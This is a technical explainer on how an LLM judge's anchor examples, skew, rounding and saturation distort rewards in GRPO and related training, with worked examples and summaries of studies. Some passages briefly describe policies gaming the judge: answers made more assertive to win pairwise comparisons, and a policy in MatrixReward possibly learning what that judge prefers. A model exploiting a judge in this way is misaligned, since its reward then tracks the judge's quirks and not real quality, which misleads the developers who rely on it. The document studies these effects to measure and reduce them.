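Pairwise comparison is better suited to choosing between two close answers to the same prompt, where a shift that affects both answers equally doesn't matter and a tie is useless. The judge should see the answers in both orders, and a close result needs repeated votes. Better results on single pairs are not enough evidence that comparison will also work better for choosing among four or more answers or for providing rewards in training.

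For ranking whole models, absolute ratings are cheaper and can work well if the judge sees the same examples with every model's answers. Ties on single prompts matter less when scores are averaged over many prompts. A team that prefers comparisons can compare every pair if it has only two or three models, or compare each model with a mid-ranked opponent if it has more. Absolute ratings are safer on public leaderboards, where developers can adapt their models' style to the judge. In the MT-Bench experiment, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, and those models rose sharply under pairwise comparison but moved much less under absolute ratings.

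## When does a shifted score change the reward used in training?

A shifted score always changes the reward, but often does not change what the policy learns. Many training methods compare an answer's reward only with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so a shift that affects them all equally cancels out. A shift matters when it differs between those answers, when rounding gives different answers the same score, or when the system also uses the absolute score, for example to decide whether an answer passes.

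### From a score to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind. With a language model judge, it works as follows.

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues sampled 64.
2. The judge scores each answer, usually in a separate call.
3. A program reads the score and uses it as the reward r, sometimes after combining it with other rewards.
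4. The program calculates each answer's group-relative advantage, A = (r − mean)/sd, where the mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of the group's rewards.
5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and a larger advantage produces a stronger push.

An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size as the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves much of the memory and compute used by the second model.

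Shao and colleagues used a trained reward model in step 2, but a prompted judge can take its place. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has the judge give a whole number from 0 to 9, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a judge's rubric score directly as the GRPO reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes systems in which the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If context makes such a judge more lenient, its verdict changes only on borderline criteria, so the reward rises for some answers and not for others.

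### Why shifts and stretches cancel

Suppose a context effect turns every reward r in a group into c + b × r, where b is positive. The mean becomes c + b × mean and the standard deviation becomes b × sd. The new advantage is therefore

(c + b × r − c − b × mean)/(b × sd) = (r − mean)/sd,

which is the same as before. Some methods only subtract the mean and don't divide by the standard deviation. The constant c still cancels, but the advantage is then b times as large.

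The next table applies both versions to the scores of 4, 6 and 8 that illustrated shifts, stretches and changed gaps at the start.

| Change | Scores | Advantages with division by sd | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 8 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Shift | 5, 7, 9 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Stretch | 3, 6, 9 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −3, 0, 3 |
| Changed gaps | 4, 7, 8 | −1.37, 0.39, 0.98 | −2.33, 0.67, 1.67 |

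These figures use the population standard deviation, as *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. Using the sample standard deviation would make every advantage in a group smaller by the same factor, which doesn't affect the argument.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation because it gives some questions more weight than others. When a question is very easy or very hard, most answers get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it makes the advantages large. *Olmo 3* (2025), a more recent training recipe, drops the division for the same reason. Without it, the size of the rewards affects the size of the updates. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) omits the division when training its reward model, and it shrinks the rewards for its translation model to between 0 and 0.1 to keep updates small.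 Dividing by the standard deviation would undo this scaling.

Division has the drawback of making tiny differences look large. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 give the last answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10 would. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a case in training a system that recommends items, where matching an item that only one of 40 people named can earn the same advantage as matching an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

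Group-relative training also discards the overall level of the scores when that level is accurate. Four poor answers of quality 5, 10, 15 and 20 get the same advantages as four good ones of quality 80, 85, 90 and 95. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of scoring answers only relative to one another, since the best of a bad group still gets a high score, but absolute ratings have the same limitation once the group mean is subtracted.

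### Why skew does not cancel

Range-frequency theory predicts that skewed examples can change the gaps between scores in a way that no choice of b and c describes. Suppose a judge rates four answers to one prompt separately on a scale from 1 to 10, with the same five anchor examples each time. We compare two sets of anchors, a mostly low set with qualities of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100, and a mostly high set with qualities of 0, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The ratings in the table, like those in the later worked examples, are calculated from the range-frequency formulas with w = 0.5, and nobody has measured them in a judge.

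| Quality of the answer | Correct score | Rating, mostly low | Rating, mostly high | Advantage, mostly low | Advantage, mostly high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 3.7 | −1.36 | −1.09 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| 75 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 95 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 1.36 | 1.55 |

With the mostly low examples, the weakest answer scores 1.8 points too high, but the advantages are the same as with the correct scores. All four answers outrank the same four examples, so they have the same frequency value. Each rating is therefore 4.1 plus half the correct score, and both the 4.1 and the half cancel when the advantages are computed.

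The mostly high examples distort the advantages because three of them lie between the answers, one between those of quality 60 and 75 and two between those of quality 75 and 95. The gaps between neighbouring ratings are 0.9, 1.6 and 2.7 points, but should be 1.8, 1.4 and 1.8. Training therefore discourages the answer of quality 60 too much and encourages the answer of quality 75 less than half as much as it should.

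The distortion therefore depends on where the examples lie relative to the answers, not on which way the set is skewed. Mostly low examples would distort a group of weak answers in the same way.

The distortion can also reverse the direction of an update. If the third answer has a quality of 69 instead of 75, it is still above the group's average of 66. Its advantage is 0.15 with the mostly low examples but −0.27 with the mostly high ones, so training with the mostly high examples would make this above-average answer less likely.

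This distortion depends on rank affecting the judge's ratings. If w were 1, each rating would depend only on the answer's position in the range, and the advantages would be correct with both sets of examples. With w = 0.8, the mostly high examples give the original four answers advantages of −1.26, −0.48, 0.29 and 1.45, which are much closer to the correct values. In the few experiments that bear on w in language models, rank seems to have a weak effect, so the distortion in practice may be smaller than in the table.

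Even a uniform stretch cancels completely only if the scores contain no noise. The mostly low examples halve the gap between the answers of quality 60 and 75, from 1.35 to 0.68 points. With as much noise as Yagubyan found (a standard deviation of about 0.6 points), the judge would score the worse answer higher about 21% of the time, up from 6% at the correct gap. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation widens the gap again but increases the noise by the same factor.

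Training can avoid the effect of changed gaps between rewards by using only their order. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. The four answers in the table get advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2 with either set of examples.

Choi and colleagues designed this method for reward models trained on comparisons, which rank answers more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. The method also discards real gaps. Answers of quality 40, 94, 95 and 96 would get the same four advantages as four evenly spaced answers, so training would discourage the answer of quality 94 even though it is almost as good as the best one.

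### Different examples for answers to the same prompt

Using only the order of the scores doesn't help if that order is wrong, which can happen when the judge sees different examples with different answers. Suppose the judge sees the mostly low examples when it rates the answers of quality 60 and 95, and the mostly high ones when it rates those of quality 40 and 75.

| Quality of the answer | Examples | Rating | Advantage | Correct advantage |
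|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Mostly high | 3.7 | −1.49 | −1.36 |
| 60 | Mostly low | 7.3 | 0.42 | −0.37 |
| 75 | Mostly high | 6.2 | −0.18 | 0.37 |
| 95 | Mostly low | 8.9 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

The answer of quality 60 now scores higher than the answer of quality 75, and both have advantages with the wrong sign. Yang and colleagues warn that any such reversal misdirects training, because GRPO depends on the order of the answers within a group. Normalising the scores later cannot repair the reversal, because the scores don't record which examples the judge saw.

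A reversal like this could occur if a system draws examples at random for every call, or retrieves the examples most similar to each answer, as some grading systems do. Retrieving examples based on the prompt is safer because every answer in the group is then scored with the same examples.

### When every answer gets a 10

Weak examples can also hide the differences between good answers. Suppose the five examples have qualities of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the policy writes answers of quality 70, 80 and 90. The judge rates each answer in a separate prompt, where that answer is the best of the six items, so all three get a 10. Every score equals the mean, so the program sets every advantage to zero and the policy learns nothing from these answers.

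This result depends on counting the answer itself as part of the range, so that each answer sets the top of its own scale. A judge that has already learned what better answers look like may use a range from 0 to 100 whatever the examples are. The frequency value would still be 1, but the range values would be 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This would give ratings of about 8.7, 9.1 and 9.6, and the correct advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. But if the examples alone set the range, the formulas give ratings above 10, and a judge whose scores are capped at 10 still returns three equal scores.

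Saturation can also be partial. If the group also contains an answer of quality 55, that answer gets a score of 8.5 and an advantage of −1.73, while the other three each get an advantage of 0.58. Training would discourage the weakest answer but treat the other three as equally good.

By this explanation, the problem should get worse during training if the examples stay the same. As the policy improves, more of its answers are better than the best example. Developers may not notice, because a high average score looks like success.

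Judges give many top scores when they rate answers separately. Yang and colleagues measured how often two judges gave translations the highest possible score when rating each candidate alone and when rating all the candidates for a source text together.

| Judge | Top scores when rating separately | Top scores when rating together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

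The ranges cover seven datasets. Yang and colleagues did not vary anchor examples, so the figures show that saturation is common but do not show that weak examples cause it. The difference between the columns fits the range-frequency account. If a judge rated the answers of quality 70, 80 and 90 in one prompt with the same five examples, the formulas would give them scores of 7.4, 8.7 and 10. But a judge that rates candidates together can also spot errors by comparing them, which would reduce the number of top scores without any range effect.

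*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with identical rewards provides no training signal, however many of its answers are wrong. Some methods therefore discard these groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes this as the main difference between GRPO and DAPO, a later variant. The recipe in *Olmo 3* also discards them and samples more prompts to keep the batch the same size. This avoids wasted updates, but the policy still learns nothing from prompts whose answers the judge scored identically.

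### Rounding

Most judges return whole numbers, so even a uniform shift can change the advantages. Suppose a group contains four answers of quality 60, 62, 64 and 66. Before rounding, each answer's rating is 2.7 points higher with the mostly low examples than with the mostly high ones, so the unrounded ratings give the same advantages.

| | Ratings | Rounded ratings | Advantages after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
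| Mostly high | 4.60, 4.69, 4.78, 4.87 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mostly low | 7.30, 7.39, 7.48, 7.57 | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The policy learns nothing with the mostly high examples, but with the mostly low ones, training pushes it strongly toward the best answer, which is only 2 points better than the next one. The correct advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The shift moved one of the four ratings across a rounding boundary, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified the effect.

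A scale from 0 to 100 would solve the problem here. The scores would be 40, 41, 42 and 43 with mostly high examples and 70, 71, 72 and 73 with mostly low ones, and the advantages would be correct in both cases. Scales vary widely in practice, and *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares several, including whole numbers from 1 to 7, whole numbers from 0 to 100 and decimals from 0 to 1. But a finer scale helps only if the judge makes full use of it, and GPT-5 didn't in Landesberg's experiment. The probability-weighted averages that Licht and colleagues used would also avoid rounding.

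### Pass marks and filters

A context effect that is harmless in GRPO can still cause errors when a system compares scores with a fixed number. If the pass mark is 7, two of the original four answers, those of quality 75 and 95, pass with the correct scores. The answer of quality 60 also passes with the mostly low examples, while only the answer of quality 95 passes with the mostly high ones.

The same applies to data filtering, where a developer trains directly on only the answers that score above a threshold. The mostly low examples produce the correct advantages in GRPO, but in filtering they push an answer that should have failed above the threshold.

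Keeping a fixed share of the data avoids this if the judge's prompt contains the same examples for every item. Shao and colleagues selected mathematical web pages this way. They ranked the pages by a small classifier's score and kept the top of the list, so shifting or stretching all the scores would not have changed which pages they kept.

A reward can also depend on a pass mark. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards that an answer earns only if another reward reaches a threshold, which keeps the policy from optimizing an easy goal, such as brevity, at the expense of a harder one. If the harder reward is a judge's score with a threshold of 7, the examples in the judge's prompt determine whether one, two or three of the four answers can earn the easier reward. This changes the answers' advantages even when the scores alone would have given the right advantages.

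### Several rewards together

Many systems add a judge's score to other rewards before calculating the advantage. A shift in the judge's score still cancels, but a stretch doesn't, because it changes how much the judge's score counts relative to the other rewards. Suppose answers within a length limit get 1 extra point, and only the answer of quality 60 qualifies. With the correct scores, its total is 7.4 and the total for the answer of quality 75 is 7.8. With the mostly low examples, the totals are 8.3 and 8.0, so the worse answer gets the higher reward.

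*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for this effect. If two rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. The correct scores of the four answers have a standard deviation of 1.81, and the mostly low-scoring examples reduce it to 0.91. If the judge's score were added to an uncorrelated reward with a standard deviation of 1, this reduction would lower the score's correlation with the advantage from 0.88 to 0.67.

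Ichihara and colleagues normalise each reward separately before adding them. They prove that adding a constant to any of the rewards, or multiplying it by a positive constant, then leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Liu and colleagues also normalise each reward separately. This removes the effect that examples with mostly low scores have on the judge's part of the total, but it does not undo the changes that examples with mostly high scores make to the gaps between the judge's scores.

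A low weight on the judge's score does not always limit its influence. If all the answers in a group get the same main reward, only the judge's score differs between them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its weight. A score multiplied by 0.01 therefore has the same effect as one multiplied by 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) makes this argument about a small extra reward for language model agents.

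When training combines a judge's score with another reward, only the other reward affects training if the judge gives every answer the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score for a reasoning trace with the chance that another model succeeds when it follows the trace.

When a system multiplies rewards instead of adding them, raising every judge score by the same amount can change which answer gets the higher reward. An answer with a judge score of 8 and a 50% success rate gets a reward of 4.0, while one with a score of 5 and a 75% success rate gets 3.75. If generously scored examples in the prompt add 2 points to both scores, the rewards become 5.0 and 5.25, so the second answer now gets the higher reward.

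### Comparing answers to different prompts

GRPO subtracts a separate mean reward for every prompt, so it doesn't matter if the judge is more generous on one prompt than on another. Other methods use one mean for a whole batch of prompts, a kind of standardisation that *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes.

Suppose a batch contains two prompts, each with answers of quality 40, 60, 75 and 95. The judge uses the mostly low examples for the first prompt and the mostly high ones for the second. The mean of all eight ratings is 6.7. When the ratings are standardised over the batch, the answer of quality 60 to the first prompt gets 0.32, while the answer of quality 75 to the second gets −0.32. Training would encourage the worse answer and discourage the better one, although the judge ordered the answers to each prompt correctly.

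Subtracting each prompt's mean prevents this error but does not make the prompts count equally. If a method then divides by one number for the whole batch, as Lin and colleagues do, or doesn't divide at all, prompts with more widely spread scores have more influence. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.96 with the mostly high examples and 0.91 with the mostly low ones. The second prompt, scored with the mostly high examples, would therefore have advantages about 2.2 times as large on average, although the answers to both prompts are equally good and equally varied.

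## What have training runs shown about absolute and comparative rewards?

No published training run appears to have changed only the judge's anchor examples and then measured the trained policy. *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges* (2025) put six demonstrations in the judge's prompt, but isolating their effect would require training at least two policies with different demonstrations and everything else the same. An ICLR 2026 paper on rubric drift comes closer. It edited the rubric in the judge's prompt, which changed the judge's preference labels and, in turn, the policy trained on them. But a rubric states the criteria directly, so editing it could easily have a larger effect than swapping the examples.

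The remaining evidence is indirect. Several teams have trained policies with absolute scores and with comparisons, and comparisons usually gave better results. A bad set of anchor examples might produce tied or poorly separated scores. These runs help show how much such scores harm training, but they can't show that examples cause them.

### When almost every answer gets full marks

*Correct Is Not Enough* describes TraceLift, a method that trains one model to write reasoning for another model, the executor, whose weights stay fixed. In the programming experiments, the executor uses the reasoning to write a program. The reward is

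reward = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × s × u,

where V is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if not, s is a quality score for the reasoning from 0 to 1, and u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

A specially trained reward model normally supplies the score s. In one test, a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supplied it instead, using the same rubric, and gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples of reasoning. Average accuracy on four programming benchmarks fell from 54.9% with the trained reward model to 51.5% with the prompted judge, slightly below the 52.3% from a reward that depended only on whether the program passed.

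A judge this generous contributes almost nothing, and u adds only the results of a few more executor runs. The judge should also do little harm, so the 0.7-point drop below the simpler reward may be noise.

The reward model that worked better also gives absolute scores, rating each piece of reasoning separately. It was trained on pairs of good and deliberately flawed reasoning for the same problem, to score the good version higher. On new maths problems it did so in 99% of pairs, with average scores of 0.93 for the good versions and 0.27 for the flawed ones. So a model that scores answers separately doesn't have to give them all full marks. But the test was easier because its flawed versions came from the same process as those in the training data.

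Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectOmni*, tackled the same problem by having the judge score answers together rather than separately. They trained a model to answer questions about people's emotions and intentions in videos. The model wrote four answers to each question, and a judge assessed whether the reasoning took account of faces, movements and the order of events. When the judge scored the answers separately, over 73% of the scores fell in the top band, from 9 to 10. The team then put all four answers in one prompt and told the judge to compare them and give different scores. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) within a group of four answers rose from 0.049 to 0.138.

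A wider spread is weak evidence of better judgment, because the judge was prompted to produce one. A judge that assigned different scores at random would produce it too. The trained policy's average accuracy on IntentBench, a benchmark of questions about intentions and emotions, would be better evidence. It rose from 69.8% to 71.9%. But the same two averages appear in another of the team's comparisons, between a policy rewarded only for attention to people and one also rewarded for following the order of events. If these are the same two policies, the gain can't be attributed to the new scoring method alone.

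In that case, the gain also depends on very few questions. The average gives equal weight to eight types of question, and one type, about when something happened, makes up only 14 of the 2,689 questions. The better policy got ten of these right instead of eight, which accounts for 1.8 of the 2.1 points. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about half a point.

### The same method with scores and with comparisons

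Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *MatrixReward*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, each with its own rubric of three to five criteria. Qwen3-8B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a larger Qwen model judged them. The reward calculation has four steps.

1. For each criterion, the judge compares all 28 pairs of answers. A tie counts as half a win.
2. A program records each answer's win rate on each criterion.
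3. The program gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers well and don't duplicate other criteria. It combines these weights with the importance that the rubric assigns to each criterion.
4. The reward is D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻). D⁺ is the answer's distance from an imaginary answer with the group's best result on every criterion, and D⁻ is its distance from one with the worst.

In one group of eight poems, for example, the best poem had a D⁺ of 0.013 and a D⁻ of 0.232, so its reward was 0.95.

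In the absolute version, the judge scored each answer separately on each criterion. The rest of the method stayed the same. The table gives the trained policies' results, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Absolute scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 85.35 | 72.33 | 13.02 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 41.23 | 36.91 | 4.32 |
| WildBench | 61.83 | 60.40 | 1.43 |
| WritingBench | 63.66 | 61.81 | 1.85 |
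| Average | 63.02 | 57.86 | 5.16 |

Both versions in this ablation used the same method for weighting the criteria and the same reward formula, so the ablation isolates the effect of the judge's observations. But comparisons also change the number of judge calls and ties, so the ablation doesn't show why comparisons worked better.

The average may overstate the improvement. Nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2 and another fifth from Arena-Hard v2, and both benchmarks use comparisons with a fixed opponent. The same Qwen model was the judge in training and on the benchmarks, so the policy may partly have learned what wins comparisons with that judge. Tripathi and colleagues found, for example, that an assertive tone helped answers much more in comparisons than in absolute ratings.

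Shen and colleagues also trained policies with other methods, which helps with the question of judge calls.

| What the judge did | Calls per group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Compared each pair on one criterion at a time (MatrixReward) | 112 | 63.0 |
| Compared each pair on all criteria in one call (MatrixReward) | 28 | 62.2 |
| Picked the better answer overall in each pair | 28 | 61.8 |
| Scored both answers in each pair, in both orders | 56 | 58.6 |
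| Scored each answer separately (DAPO) | 8 | 56.1 |

More judge calls don't reliably give a better policy. Cutting them from 112 to 28 lowered MatrixReward's score by only 0.8 points, and a method with 56 calls did worse than two with 28. However, no absolute method in the table used a comparable number of calls. With 112 calls, the judge could have scored each of the eight answers 14 times, and averaging those scores would have reduced noise and ties. Shen and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be real.

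Better use of the rubric explains part of MatrixReward's result. When the reward was a plain weighted average of the win rates on each criterion, the policy averaged 59.8, less than with a single overall comparison per pair. Using the distance formula instead raised the average to 63.0. With the full MatrixReward calculation applied to absolute scores, the policy averaged 57.9, compared with 56.1 for DAPO, the best of the ordinary absolute methods.

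Distorted gaps between the scores don't seem to be the main reason absolute scores did worse. GOPO, which uses only the order of the scores, averaged 53.5, while ordinary GRPO averaged 54.8. Discarding the gaps between win rates made little difference either (61.5 instead of 61.8). The judge's comparisons apparently produced a more useful order than its absolute scores did. The test is imperfect because GOPO combined scores for separate criteria while GRPO used one overall score. The runs also weren't designed to vary the anchor examples, so they provide little evidence about the effect of skewed ones.

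### Rewarding wins against fixed opponents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, used a simpler reward of 0.1 for each comparison an answer won. Their judge was a Llama model fine-tuned to compare two answers and give reasons. In one version, the judge compared each of the policy's eight answers with the other seven, and in another, with eight reference opponents.

The reference opponents came from a reference policy that training didn't update. An answer that beats five of the eight therefore gets 0.5 throughout training, provided the judge is consistent. If the opponents came from the current policy, they would improve along with it, and the same answer might later beat only three and get 0.3.

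This stability matters less in GRPO, because a drop that affects every answer's reward equally cancels out. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with fixed opponents scored 39.4%, and the one whose answers competed with each other scored 38.7%. Wang and colleagues credit the stable standard for the higher score, but training with fixed opponents also used 64 comparisons per group, while the other method used 28.

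Both versions did better than a baseline that scored 35.8%. The baseline's reward was the probability that the judge preferred an answer to the current policy's own most likely answer, so it was also comparative. Training with a reward model that gave absolute scores led to 33.2%. That model learned from the same preference labels as the judge but without the written reasons, so its lower result can't be attributed to absolute scoring alone.

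The team also gave the baseline as many judge calls as RRC, this time with a smaller judge. The baseline reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while the two versions of RRC reached 36.4% and 35.8%. Extra calls therefore don't explain the gain, and a finer reward is likelier to. Repeating a comparison with one opponent mainly makes that verdict more reliable, whereas comparing against eight different opponents can sort the answers into as many as nine levels.

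When a judge reasons before its verdict, its probabilities often don't provide such levels. In a related model that judged answers one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many answers of different quality would have received almost the same reward.

A reward that counts wins against fixed opponents is equivalent to the frequency value from range-frequency theory, with no weight on the range value. The choice of opponents can therefore distort the reward as skewed anchor examples do, but more strongly. For example, suppose a consistent judge compares answers of quality 40, 60, 75 and 95 with five opponents. The correct advantages are −1.36, −0.37, 0.37 and 1.36.

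| Quality of the opponents | Wins for the four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 1, 1, 2, 4 | −0.82, −0.82, 0, 1.63 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 100 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Evenly spread opponents give almost the right advantages. The mostly low set gives no signal, because every answer beats the same four opponents. A fixed set can end up like this during training, since the policy improves and the opponents don't. A real judge makes mistakes, so the win counts may still differ. But those differences would mostly be errors, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify them.

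Stronger opponents would restore the differences, but the standard would no longer be fixed. Comparing the policy's answers with each other preserves the differences, because the opponents improve with the policy.

Adding more opponents of the same kind improved the trained policy, but most of the gain came with the first 8 or 16. At 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a large set contains many similar answers, so the extra comparisons add little information.

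### Better judgments or fewer ties?

Open-ended answers have no known true value, so it is hard to tell whether comparisons helped because they were more accurate or because they produced fewer ties. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, avoided this problem by using LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The game's own reward gives each flight a known return.

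Two Gemini models read 2,046 short descriptions, divided into 279 groups, of what happened after a given point in a flight. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions in a group, or picked the better of two. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs the judge ordered correctly, with a tie counting as half.

| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Picking the better of two | Pairs with tied scores |
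|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ranking did better than scoring even though it took fewer calls, two per group (one for each of two orders) compared with about seven. Its advantage has much more to do with producing fewer ties. When scoring, Flash gave nearly half of the descriptions either a 0 or a 9, which left many of them tied, but its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs.

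Leaving out the tied pairs raises the accuracy of the scores to about 63% for Flash-Lite, close to its ranking accuracy, and 61% for Flash. But pairs with different scores are probably easier than average, so ranking might also have done better on them. All three formats were close to chance when two flights had almost the same return, but ranking and direct comparison were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than scoring when the returns clearly differed.

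None of the formats was very accurate, partly because the game's reward didn't quite match the goal in the prompt. In pairs where one spacecraft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, the judges agreed with the game's reward only 62–66% of the time. In 76% of the flights that ran out of time, the spacecraft was already standing still on the ground. These flights missed the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly, which the goal in the prompt didn't mention.

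Comparisons didn't clearly help when the numbers were exact. In four control tasks, Yu found no significant difference between training on the returns and training only on which return was higher. The results varied so much that he could show that the two methods were equivalent in only one task. Still, the results suggest that comparisons help because judges score badly, not because a comparative reward is better in itself.

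Yu also trained a small control policy on a judge's rankings. The spacecraft now had to land on the left half of the pad, a requirement that the game's own reward ignores. Across five runs, 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for policies trained on the game's reward. But only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when training used error-free comparisons. Early in training almost every flight crashed, and the judge could hardly tell a bad crash from a slightly better one. Yu didn't train a policy on the judge's scores, so this pilot doesn't show how much difference the judge's more accurate rankings made.

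### When training needs the level of the score

A developer filtering training data needs to know whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another, and comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't show this. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well scores work for such filtering, mostly with trained reward models that score one answer at a time.

For each of six reward models, researchers set a score threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness. The same thresholds kept 26–35% of the answers in the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the thresholds for five of the six models kept 46–60%. The answers in the two datasets came from different sources, so more of those in HelpSteer2 may have deserved to pass. Even so, a threshold chosen on one dataset may not keep the same share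 of answers in another. Changing the anchor examples could also alter the pass rate, but the researchers didn't test that in this experiment.

Subtracting each prompt's average score, as GRPO does, made filtering worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each average from separate answers to the same prompt, subtracted it, and kept the top 30% of HelpSteer answers. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average human rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It also fell when the scores came from prompted judges, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Ratings fell because the subtraction made the filter keep fewer answers from prompts with better answers and more from prompts with worse ones.

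Ranking answers to the same prompt more accurately didn't guarantee a better selection either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that differed only in whether they had a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger size, the model without the target ordered more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average.

Better data selection may not lead to a better policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data filtered with and without the subtraction and found no difference between the resulting policies.

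## How can the effect be measured and reduced?

A researcher can measure the effect by having a judge rate the same answers with several sets of examples that differ only in spread and skew. This would be cheap, since Sunkavalli spent about $460 on 110,571 calls and the experiment below takes only 14,000, though with longer prompts.

### The experiment step by step

The judge rates answers from 0 to 100, so that an answer's correct score is the same as its quality.

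1. Choose 200 answers and use the same ones in every condition.
2. Estimate their quality without using the judge, from human ratings or many pairwise comparisons. Do the same for the examples.
3. Build six sets of five examples by crossing two spreads with three skews.
4. Show each set once with its scores and once without them, which makes 12 conditions.
5. Add a condition with no examples and another with irrelevant text of the same length.
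6. Rotate the examples so that each one comes last equally often.
7. Rate every answer five times in each condition, with a new prompt each time and the conditions in random order.

These are the qualities of the examples.

| | Mostly low | Even | Mostly high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0, 27, 30, 33, 100 | 0, 33, 50, 67, 100 | 0, 67, 70, 73, 100 |
| Narrow | 25, 27, 30, 33, 75 | 25, 33, 50, 67, 75 | 25, 67, 70, 73, 75 |

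For an answer whose quality is between 33 and 67, changing the spread affects only the range value, and changing the skew affects only the frequency value. The average quality of the examples is 38, 50 or 62 depending on the skew, but is the same for both spreads. So if scores are pulled toward the average, skew should change them and spread should not, while if the judge interpolates, neither should. Each set of examples needs several versions with different texts, because otherwise a quirk of one text could look like an effect of skew.

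It matters that every condition uses the same answers, because if an answer appears in only one, we can't tell whether its score comes from its quality or its context. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this argument about correcting judges' biases in general. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the wording of the instructions seemed to change how race affected ratings of applications, but the difference disappeared when the comparison used the same applications.

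Pairwise comparisons give only the differences between answers, so a few human ratings have to set the ends of the quality scale. The judge must also be able to tell good examples from bad ones. When Guerra and colleagues checked this, their judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and incorrect ones 2.32. The gap of 1.59 points grew to 3.30 when the prompt included the correct answer.

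The irrelevant text serves as a control, because any extra text can move a score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave judges either factual notes about the research proposals they were scoring or irrelevant notes in the same format. On one set of proposals, the irrelevant notes shifted a Qwen judge's scores by 0.33 standard deviations, while the factual notes shifted them by only 0.04. Without the irrelevant notes for comparison, a researcher might attribute any shift to the facts.

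### Fitting w

The original range-frequency formula assumes that the judge relies entirely on the examples. A more realistic version includes U, the judge's average rating of the answer without examples, and c, the total weight on the examples:

rating = (1 − c) × U + 100c × [wR + (1 − w)F].

If irrelevant text shifts the scores, the average rating with that text is a better choice for U.

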